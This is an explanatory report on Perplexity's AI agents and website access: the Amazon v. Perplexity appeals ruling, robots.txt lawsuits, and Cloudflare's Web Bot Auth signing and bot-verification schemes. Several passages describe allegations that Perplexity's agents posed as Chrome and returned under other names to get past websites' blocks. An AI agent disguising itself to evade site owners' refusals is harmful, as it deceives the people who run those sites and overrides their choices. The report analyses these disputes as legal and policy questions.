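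That is a real drawback, and it explains why a company might be tempted to hide its agent, but it doesn't show that the refusals are wrong. CNN may want to serve human readers and refuse AI assistants, and a disguised agent takes that choice away. The reply is stronger when nobody at the website chose to refuse assistants, for instance because Cloudflare's default settings blocked them and the owner never looked at those settings. Even then, the assistant can report the refusal and give the user a link. Most people can open the page themselves with one click, but the link may be useless to somebody who depends on software to read the page aloud, and in that case the website's owner owes an explanation.

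## What a US appeals court decided about who visits a website

On 4 August 2026, exactly a year after Cloudflare published its accusation, a US appeals court accepted an argument closely related to Perplexity's defence. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that under the federal law against hacking, it is the assistant's user, not Perplexity, who visits Amazon's website. No court appears to have ruled on Cloudflare's accusation itself.

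### The course of the case

Comet's assistant can search Amazon for a product and buy it through the user's own account. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Amazon noticed the assistant in the store in early August 2025, around the time of Cloudflare's post. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had tried to conceal the assistant by "misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome" and had refused a request to act openly. Amazon had also tried to block the assistant by technical means, but according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), neither the letter nor the blocks kept it out.

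Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon's central charge was that Perplexity committed computer fraud by failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person. Amazon alleged in its complaint, as quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer". Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

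On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is in progress. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access, barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

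Three judges heard the appeal in June and vacated the injunction on 4 August. Two weeks later Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, as Yona reported for the legal website FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the latest reported step in the case. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted.

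### How Comet opens a page

Suppose a user tells the assistant to find a kettle on Amazon. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's instruction. AI systems there determine the next step, such as typing "kettle" into the search box, and send it back. The assistant carries it out, the browser requests the next page, and the cycle repeats until the kettle is in the basket.

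Amazon therefore receives requests only from the user's computer. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026) adds that Comet handles logins as other browsers do. The password stays on the user's device. After a login, Amazon sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the user, and the browser returns it with later requests. Any page content that Perplexity's servers receive comes from the user's computer.

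McSherry and her colleagues wrote on behalf of five organisations that supported Perplexity, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, and the browser maker Mozilla. The judges nevertheless relied on their description of the system. EFF quotes the court as finding that it "articulates the nature of the system most clearly". Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court also found it consistent with both companies' descriptions. If Amazon can now show that Perplexity's servers contact the store directly, the court's main factual premise will be wrong.

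### Why the court held that the user visits Amazon

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law of 1986. Under it, a company can sue whoever intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation or beyond it, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on the word "accesses". Its reasoning went roughly like this:

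1. Accessing a computer means entering it or a particular part of it. The court took this definition from *Van Buren*, a Supreme Court decision of 2021.
2. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's, so Perplexity does not enter Amazon's computers by that route.
3. The assistant cannot be the one who enters, because the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
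4. The user enters, with the assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but this alone does not amount to entry.
5. If the wording is ambiguous, the court must read it against liability, because the same words define a crime. Amazon's reading could also make criminals of ordinary users who helped the assistant get in.

The third step matters less than its prominence in the commentary suggests. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a definition of "whoever" that includes companies, and both people and companies can use tools to break into computers. After classing the assistant as a tool, the judges still had to decide whether Perplexity or the shopper was using it. They answered that question in the fourth step, which is the one open to dispute.

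At the hearing in June, one of the judges, Eric Tung, offered an analogy that favoured Amazon. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, he said one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Perplexity preferred to compare the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Neither comparison fits very well. Someone who hands over a key normally stays outside, but here the user's own browser makes every request. Safari fills in a form that the user has chosen to open, whereas Perplexity's servers determine which pages and buttons the assistant tries next. Rijo reports that the judges did not choose between the two analogies.

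Earlier cases did not settle the matter either. In *Power Ventures*, on which Chesney had relied, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable after its service caused messages to be sent through Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the case differed because Power Ventures' own systems reached Facebook without going through a user's machine. In *BrandTotal*, a lower court had refused to hold a company liable for a browser extension that collected only data Facebook had already sent to the user. Comet falls between the two cases because its assistant does more than collect data, but Perplexity's servers do not contact the website.

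Amazon also lost under California's computer crime law, where the judges again held that the user was the relevant person. That law defines access more broadly and covers a person who causes it, which might seem to include a company whose servers send the instructions. The judges explained this part of the decision more briefly, and it is probably easier to challenge.

### What the ruling leaves open

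The court ruled before any trial, so the judges considered only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far and whether it needed protection in the meantime. They thought its evidence of harm was weak and held that an injunction would needlessly hold back a new technology. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss. They also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself count as accessing the website.

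The court dealt with only two statutes and one product. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, and they did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable for a tort, a civil wrong such as interfering with someone else's property. Rijo's summary that websites face "agent traffic no statute lets them bar" therefore overstates the ruling.

The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through terms of service for its users. An earlier case suggests that this reservation matters. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, which had copied public LinkedIn profiles, on the same anti-hacking law. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts, the lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

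Amazon also seems to be turning to contract law. Constantin reports that Amazon's new filing against Perplexity relies on it. Amazon's block on Muse, an assistant from Meta, began the evening before and relies on it too. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

If that wording makes the visit the user's own, the user may also be responsible for what the agent does, including any breach of the website's terms. Perplexity has itself told users that its agents act for them. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in his comments below McCarthy's article whether Amazon could now sue people who use Comet. He thinks websites need some legal power to refuse visitors but will claim too much of it, and he does not expect an easy answer.

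### Comet and the visits Cloudflare described

In August 2025 Perplexity argued that the person who asks for a page is the one visiting it. The Ninth Circuit has since accepted a version of that argument, even for a system in which Perplexity's servers choose many of the steps. But the judges relied on the path the request took as well as on the person's instruction, and the visits Cloudflare described took a different path.

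| | Comet's assistant on Amazon | Perplexity-User | Undeclared visits attributed to Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer that requests the page | The user's own | Perplexity's server | A remote computer, perhaps a supplier's |
| Address the website sees | The user's | On Perplexity's published list | Outside the list, in several ASNs |
| Name the website sees | Chrome | Perplexity-User | Chrome |
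| Login | The user's account, for purchases | None | None on the test sites |

When the person who wants to know the museum's Sunday opening time asks Comet's assistant to look at the museum's website, their own computer requests the page, but when they ask Perplexity's answer engine, a remote server requests it instead. The Ninth Circuit's second step, that Perplexity does not communicate with the website, would be false for any visit from Perplexity's own servers. Cooley warns developers that agents that do not relay requests through the user's computer carry more legal risk.

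A browser rented from Browserbase would be a harder case. Perplexity could still say that its own servers never contacted the museum's website, but the browser would be a tool that Perplexity rented and instructed. The person who asked about Sunday opening might not know the browser existed. The court's reasoning about tools could therefore count against Perplexity, though no judge has yet considered such an arrangement.

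The undeclared visits did not necessarily break the anti-hacking law. The museum's opening hours are on a public page, and in the hiQ case the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". A website owner would have to argue that a firewall rule against Perplexity's agents made the page private with respect to Perplexity, even though everyone else could read it. The owner would also have to show $5,000 of loss, which few small websites could do over some visits to a page of opening hours.

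The ruling is not evidence of what happened in 2025 either, because the judges did not examine Cloudflare's test sites, its traffic counts or Perplexity's use of Browserbase.

### The question of the name

Amazon's complaint about the use of Chrome's name resembles Cloudflare's and dates from the same month. Ropes & Gray state that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. This shows that Perplexity was willing to leave an agent unlabelled on a website whose owner wanted to block it, which makes Cloudflare's account a little more believable. But Comet is also an ordinary browser that people control themselves. Amazon objected that the string didn't show when the assistant had taken over, whereas Cloudflare alleged that Perplexity's software used its own name first and switched to another when a website refused it.

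The Ninth Circuit stopped at the question of who the visitor was, so it did not need to decide whether the missing label was deceptive. It neither approved nor condemned the use of Chrome's name. A false name might help to show that a visitor knew it had no authorisation, but if the user is the one who enters Amazon's computers, the name Perplexity's software sends makes no difference under this law.

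The decision may still make undeclared agents more common. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their agents use. A company that follows this advice will run its agent on the user's computer, as Perplexity does with Comet. This design is the safest under the anti-hacking law but also the hardest for websites to recognise, and they may mistake the agent for a person unless the company labels it.

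### The legal force of robots.txt

Amazon's case was about accounts and terms of service. A court in New York has dealt more directly with robots.txt, in Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, alleged that OpenAI's training-data crawler, GPTBot, had copied its articles despite being disallowed in robots.txt. It argued that this violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

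Stein (2025) dismissed the claim that ignoring robots.txt circumvents an access control on 15 December 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. An access control, he wrote, must require a visitor to supply information or go through a process before getting the work, as a password or encryption does. A crawler can read a page without doing anything about robots.txt. The judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to the lawn. He added that even if the file were a control, ignoring it would not be circumvention, which requires an act that disables or gets past the control.

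Ziff Davis tried again, alleging in more detail that reputable crawlers obey the file by default, that OpenAI had encouraged websites to rely on it, and that OpenAI had then reconfigured GPTBot to ignore it. In his second opinion (2025), three days after the first, Stein assumed all this was true but still refused the amendment as futile. The file's instructions remain "precatory", meaning they are requests, no matter how many operators obey them.

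GPTBot is clearly a crawler, so Stein's reasoning does not depend on whether a user asked for the page. Under his reading of this part of copyright law, an owner's claim based on robots.txt alone would fail even if Perplexity-User were a crawler. Other courts need not follow the ruling, which came from a trial judge and covers only one provision. It also does not affect ordinary copyright claims, several of which Ziff Davis is pursuing against OpenAI.

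A robots.txt file can have more force if other software enforces it. Ziff Davis cited *Healthcare Advocates*, a 2007 Pennsylvania decision in which a court treated robots.txt as a technological measure. Stein distinguished that case because the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had been set up so that a robots.txt file prevented users from viewing the archived site.

A firewall rule is closer to that case because it refuses the page. Returning under Chrome's name is also deliberate, unlike ignoring a file. A defendant could answer that a rule matching only a name does little to control access, since it requires no password or test. Stein's case did not involve a firewall, and he did not decide the point. Reddit's circumvention claim against SerpApi is going ahead and may bring courts closer to deciding it, because Google's SearchGuard does test visitors.

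## How agents have declared their identity since the dispute

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the undeclared visitor to a blocking rule that every customer could use.

The rule blocked visits made under Chrome's name, while the delisting affected PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, which had used their own names. According to Cloudflare's technical documentation page *Verified bots*, its bot protection had let verified bots through by default on every plan. A verified PerplexityBot could therefore still read the museum's pages if the museum turned on general bot protection, but after the delisting that setting could block it. Customers could already block Perplexity's agents while they were verified, and those who complained had blocked both.

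Penalising visits in which a crawler identifies itself is an odd response to a complaint about disguise, and it gives operators another reason to hide their identity. But Cloudflare could hardly keep vouching for a company it was publicly accusing of evasion.

### Perplexity's listing today

Perplexity may well be back on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, though the evidence is indirect. Cloudflare's July 2026 documentation gives Perplexity-User as an example of a verified AI assistant. Botcrawl, an independent catalogue, also marks the company's index crawler as verified in its *PerplexityBot* entry, last checked on 20 May 2026. Neither source is conclusive. Cloudflare's other examples include Google Bard, a name Google dropped in 2024, so nobody seems to have revised the examples carefully, and Botcrawl rates its confidence as only medium. Cloudflare's *Bot reference*, from April 2026,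 lists both Perplexity agents but does not say which of its entries are verified.

If Perplexity-User is verified, Cloudflare applies its rules for verified bots less strictly than they are written. The rules require a bot to identify itself in a way that websites can check, obey robots.txt, and have no record of evading site owners' preferences. Perplexity says that Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt.

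Enforcement may become stricter. On 16 October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* announced a system that keeps checking whether verified bots honour robots.txt and error 429 ("too many requests"). Some operators have declared that robots.txt may not apply to their agents. Those agents would fail the robots.txt check unless Cloudflare exempts user-requested fetches.

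### What Cloudflare asks of bot operators

Corral and colleagues set out five norms along with their accusation:

- Operators should identify their bots honestly, with a unique name, a way to get in touch, and either published IP addresses or cryptographic signatures.
- Their bots should not flood websites, collect sensitive data or use stealth to avoid detection.
- Each bot should have a clear purpose that site owners can look up.
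- Each activity should have its own bot, so that owners can allow one and refuse another.
- Bots should respect robots.txt and rate limits, and never bypass security protections.

Several of these preferences are Cloudflare's own policy, although the engineers attributed them to "the Internet". RFC 9309, which covers robots.txt, recommends that crawlers use an honest name. It neither requires nor recommends that operators publish their IP addresses or run a separate bot for each activity.

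Perplexity's two declared agents already nominally met some of the norms, including the one about published IP addresses. But an address can be a weak identifier even for an honest operator. A small company usually rents its servers, so its addresses belong to a cloud provider and may later pass to another customer. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that little connects such an address to the company using it. Buying addresses is expensive, and they may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and their document is the current draft of Web Bot Auth, a way for bots to sign their requests.

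### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

Cloudflare announced Web Bot Auth in May 2025, three months before the dispute. Its purpose, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), is to let a website verify which service sent a request without relying on the sender's own claim.

Suppose a company with the domain assistant.example runs an AI assistant, and someone asks the assistant when the museum opens on Sundays.

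1. In advance, the company creates a key pair, which consists of two matching codes. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone who has the public key can check those signatures but cannot make new ones.
2. The company publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed place on its own domain.
3. When the assistant requests the museum's page, it signs selected parts of the request with the private key and adds three lines, called headers, to the request.
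4. The museum's server, or Cloudflare on its behalf, reads the domain in one of those headers and fetches the company's key directory. It can keep a copy, so it need not fetch the file for every visit.
5. It finds the right public key and checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired.
6. The museum then applies its own policy to the visitor, which may be to serve the page, limit the number of requests or refuse.

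The signed request looks like this, with the long codes and the company's address shortened:

```
GET /opening-hours HTTP/1.1
Host: museum.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796000000;expires=1796000300;
    keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k8Tz...:
```

The Signature-Agent header gives the museum the location of the keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers: the method (GET, which asks for a page), the museum's domain, the path of the page, and the Signature-Agent header itself. It also identifies the key and gives the times when the signature was created and when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. This signature is valid for five minutes. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours.

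The last header contains the signature. To check it, the museum's server assembles the covered parts from the request it received. If somebody has changed the path from /opening-hours to /staff, the signature no longer matches.

An agent can sign its requests and still send Chrome's user-agent string, which it may need for pages to display properly. The ChatGPT agent that Willison logged in August 2025 did this. So an operator with a good technical reason to send a browser's name can still identify itself. But to refuse such a visit, the museum would need a rule that matches the signature's address instead of the user-agent string.

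### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever signed those parts of the request had a private key matching one of the company's published keys. An impostor could copy the assistant's name and Signature-Agent header, but could not produce a valid signature without the private key.

This protection depends on websites checking that the signing key belongs to the address in the header, as Meunier and Major require. Otherwise, an impostor could sign with its own key and put assistant.example in the header. A website that had seen that key before and looked keys up only by ID would find the signature valid and attribute the visit to the assistant.

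Anyone who obtains a copy of the signature can send it to the same website again until it expires. If the signature covers only the museum's domain, it works for any page there, so a careful operator also signs the method and the path. Someone who steals the private key can do more damage. The company can remove the matching public key from its directory, but websites will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh their copies of the directory. The sample directory in the draft's August version, also by Meunier and Major, lets websites keep a copy for a day.

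Meunier and Major write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". The signature does not prove that the company is honest, that a person asked for the page or that nobody will store the text. An operator with a bad reputation can also move to a new domain and start again.

That limits its use against the behaviour Cloudflare described. An agent that wanted to pass for a person would not sign its requests, and ordinary browsers do not sign theirs either. Meunier and Major warn websites against drawing any conclusion from a missing signature about whether a visitor is automated, human or evasive. If the undeclared visitor returned without a signature, Cloudflare would still have to recognise it by fingerprinting.

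Signing requests is also difficult for software that runs on users' own computers. Perplexity could not keep a shared private key secret in its Comet browser, because anyone who installed Comet could try to extract it. Giving each user a separate key would conflict with the draft, which aims to prevent tracking by forbidding keys tied to a particular person. Perplexity's servers could sign each of the assistant's requests instead, but Perplexity would have to choose to do this, and it declined to label the assistant when Amazon asked.

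### The proposal at the IETF

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 9309, approved a working group for it on 23 October 2025. The group planned to send its technical specifications for final review by the end of April 2026, according to its charter in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. It missed that date and did not adopt Meunier and Major's text as a working-group document until 1 September 2026. That version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it, and the group can still change any part of the text.

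Three participants had doubts from the start. At a meeting in Montréal in November 2025, they pushed back on the documents and asked the group to define the problem and the use cases first, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). One of them, Brian Campbell, suggested that visitors could prove their identity with less overhead while setting up the encrypted connection. The August draft includes a table of eight uses, such as limiting the number of requests from one agent and matching a crawler to its name in robots.txt.

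The charter covers both crawlers and AI agents that retrieve pages for users, so the group did not have to decide whether Perplexity-User is a crawler. It excludes authenticating end users, assigning reputations to bots, and distinguishing people from bots that do not take part. The standard will therefore help websites recognise agents that sign their requests, but websites will have to deal with other agents as they did in 2025.

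### Signed agents, and the dispute with signatures

Later in August 2025, without waiting for the standard, Cloudflare announced a class of "signed agents" in Lee's *The age of agents*. To join, an agent had to act mainly for end users rather than a single company and comply with Cloudflare's policy, and its platform had to sign its requests. The first outside members were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Anchor Browser and Browserbase, the supplier that Perplexity had named less than a month earlier.

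Browserbase compared its signature to a passport and wrote that an AI carrying it "represents a trustworthy human". The signature proves only that the request came through Browserbase, so a website's operator has to trust Browserbase to choose its customers well.

Suppose the museum blocks Perplexity-User, and Perplexity then opens the page through a Browserbase browser. What the museum learns depends on who signs:

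| Who signs | What the museum learns | Whom it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Browserbase | The request came through Browserbase, from an unnamed customer | All of Browserbase's customers |
| Perplexity and Browserbase | Perplexity signed the request and Browserbase forwarded it | Perplexity alone |
| Nobody | Nothing about the sender | Visitors that fingerprinting or a challenge catches |

If all of Browserbase's browsers had signed their requests as Browserbase in the summer of 2025, Cloudflare could have counted how many of the 3 to 6 million daily requests came through Browserbase and easily tested Perplexity's explanation. But the signatures would not have distinguished Perplexity's requests from those of Browserbase's other customers, which was the main point in dispute.

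The draft contains an example in which a user's agent signs a request and a remote browser adds a second signature that also covers the agent's. Meunier and Major note that this does not prove that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. With both signatures, the museum would at least have known that both had handled the request. The arrangement depends on Perplexity's cooperation, though, because a company that used a cloud browser to get around a block would leave out its own signature.

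Customers of a cloud browser can also have their own identity. Lee gives the example of Cloudflare's URL Scanner, which runs on Cloudflare's cloud browser but signs its requests with a different key. The scanner qualified as a verified bot, while the browser, which customers use for many purposes, did not. If Browserbase offered the same arrangement, Perplexity could use it for its "highly specialized tasks" and still identify itself as Perplexity.

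It is unclear whether Perplexity signs any of its requests today. The entries for its agents in Cloudflare's list of AI crawlers do not mention signatures. Being listed as a verified bot would not prove that Perplexity signs requests either, because an operator can qualify by publishing a list of its IP addresses, which Perplexity does. A site owner could check by looking for a Signature-Agent header in a genuine visit from Perplexity-User.

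### Transitive trust

Cloudflare uses the term "transitive trust" for the problem with Browserbase's signature. The museum may trust Browserbase without trusting everyone who rents its browsers.

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare merged its signed agents into its verified bots and began labelling each entry "direct", if only the operator can send requests as that bot, or "intermediary", if others can too, as with Browserbase. The entry for Cloudflare's own cloud browser, Browser Run, is labelled "intermediary" and gives the address of its key directory. Browser Run's crawling function has a separate identity, so a website can block bulk crawling through Browser Run and still allow its other visits.

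The label shows the museum that an unknown customer is behind the visit, but does not identify the customer. Cloudflare is therefore experimenting with the Forwarded header, which servers that relay requests already use to pass on details of the original sender. An intermediary could use it to tell websites something about the end user.

By November 2026, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) had proposed a collaborative approach to agents that hide their users from websites. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that websites can now use a Hashed User ID to act against a single account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code calculated from other data, such as an account number. The same data always produces the same code, so a website can recognise a returning account without learning whose it is.

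How easily the museum could block Perplexity would depend on whose account the code represented. The person asking about Sunday opening is a customer of Perplexity, which is a customer of Browserbase. If the code represented Perplexity's account at Browserbase, the museum could stop Perplexity's visits through Browserbase by blocking that one code, at least until Perplexity opened another account. If it represented the person's account, the museum would have to block Perplexity's users one at a time, even though its objection was to Perplexity.

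Giving each person a code also raises a privacy problem. If the code were the same on every website, site owners could compare records and track that person across sites. A different code for each website would avoid this. Rijo writes that a coalition of unnamed members is taking agent identity to the IETF. Any proposal to authenticate end users would fall outside the Web Bot Auth group's current charter.

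### Search, Agent and Training

Cloudflare has also given site owners simpler controls over agents that do identify themselves. Since July 2026, as Lee and Becker announced, all customers have been able to make separate choices about three activities: crawling to build an index (Search), visiting a page on behalf of a person (Agent) and collecting text to train AI models (Training). Cloudflare can give one bot several of these labels, and has eight more for other activities, such as making purchases or checking advertisements.

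In this scheme, PerplexityBot should count as Search and Perplexity-User as Agent. Cloudflare's controls now reflect the distinction Perplexity insisted on, but for the opposite purpose of letting websites refuse users' agents.

Since 15 September 2026, new domains have blocked agents by default on pages with advertisements. This doesn't affect a new museum website without advertisements, but a new local newspaper funded by advertising would block Perplexity-User on pages with advertisements unless the owner changed the setting.

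Cloudflare's definition of Search includes collecting text for databases that AI systems use to answer questions. Under the default, the newspaper would therefore block Perplexity from fetching a page for a particular reader but could still admit the crawler that fills Perplexity's index. The reader might get an answer from an older copy of the article, and the newspaper would still lose the reader's visit.

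Defaults also make it harder to know what an owner wants. Cloudflare's *Say it once* (2026) introduced a feature that automatically changes a site's robots.txt file to match its Search, Agent and Training settings. This spares owners from maintaining the file and keeps it from contradicting the firewall. But if an owner has never looked at the settings, a refusal in robots.txt may be Cloudflare's choice rather than the owner's.

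On the day the new defaults took effect, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" designation for crawlers that serve more than one purpose, as part of a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Site owners can stay in search results while refusing to let AI companies train on their pages. In August 2025, Cloudflare had told operators to use a separate bot for each activity. The designation lets one crawler combine activities if site owners can still control each one separately. This serves the same aim, but it also spares some very large companies from splitting their crawlers. The designation concerns search and training, so it doesn't settle how websites should treat an agent sent by a user.

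### Who decides which agents are acceptable

In 2025, Perplexity warned of an internet where access depends on the approval of "infrastructure controllers". Identity schemes make that worry more concrete. Operators must apply through Cloudflare's dashboard to be listed in its directory. Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) describes how applicants can track their submissions and declare what their bots do with content. Cloudflare decides whether to accept a bot, can change its category if its behaviour does not match the declaration, and can remove it for breaking the rules.

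Cloudflare's decisions affect a large part of the web, and its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to its customers' sites is automated. Cloudflare investigated Perplexity, published the accusation and imposed the penalty, and it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The accusation may be right, but no independent body reviewed it before Perplexity lost its listing.

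Cloudflare's best reply is that the protocol does not depend on its list. Any operator with a domain can publish a key, and any website can check a signature without asking Cloudflare. Programmers have already written modules for two common web servers, Apache and Caddy. Under its charter, the working group is to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and address the effects on the openness of the web. A related proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), gives agents a standard format for publishing their identity, purpose and expected request rates. It would create a public register of the fields in that format, not a list of approved agents. Cloudflare can also say that its customers make the final decision, since they can admit an agent it has not verified or refuse one it has.

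This addresses the fear that Cloudflare will control who can have an identity, but not the fear that it will control which identities websites accept. A new company can sign every request correctly and still be unknown to the museum, which will probably rely on someone else to judge whether to let it in. The working group has excluded reputation from its task, so that judgement will come from private lists. Cloudflare's list has a large advantage because the company already handles traffic for so many websites, and many owners will never change its default settings.

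*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a different kind of scheme, which would let a website separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit how many requests they make, without linking a request to a particular sender. That could make lists of company names less powerful, because a bot would not have to reveal its operator on each visit. The scheme would be less useful to the customers who complained to Cloudflare in 2025, because they wanted to block one specific company.
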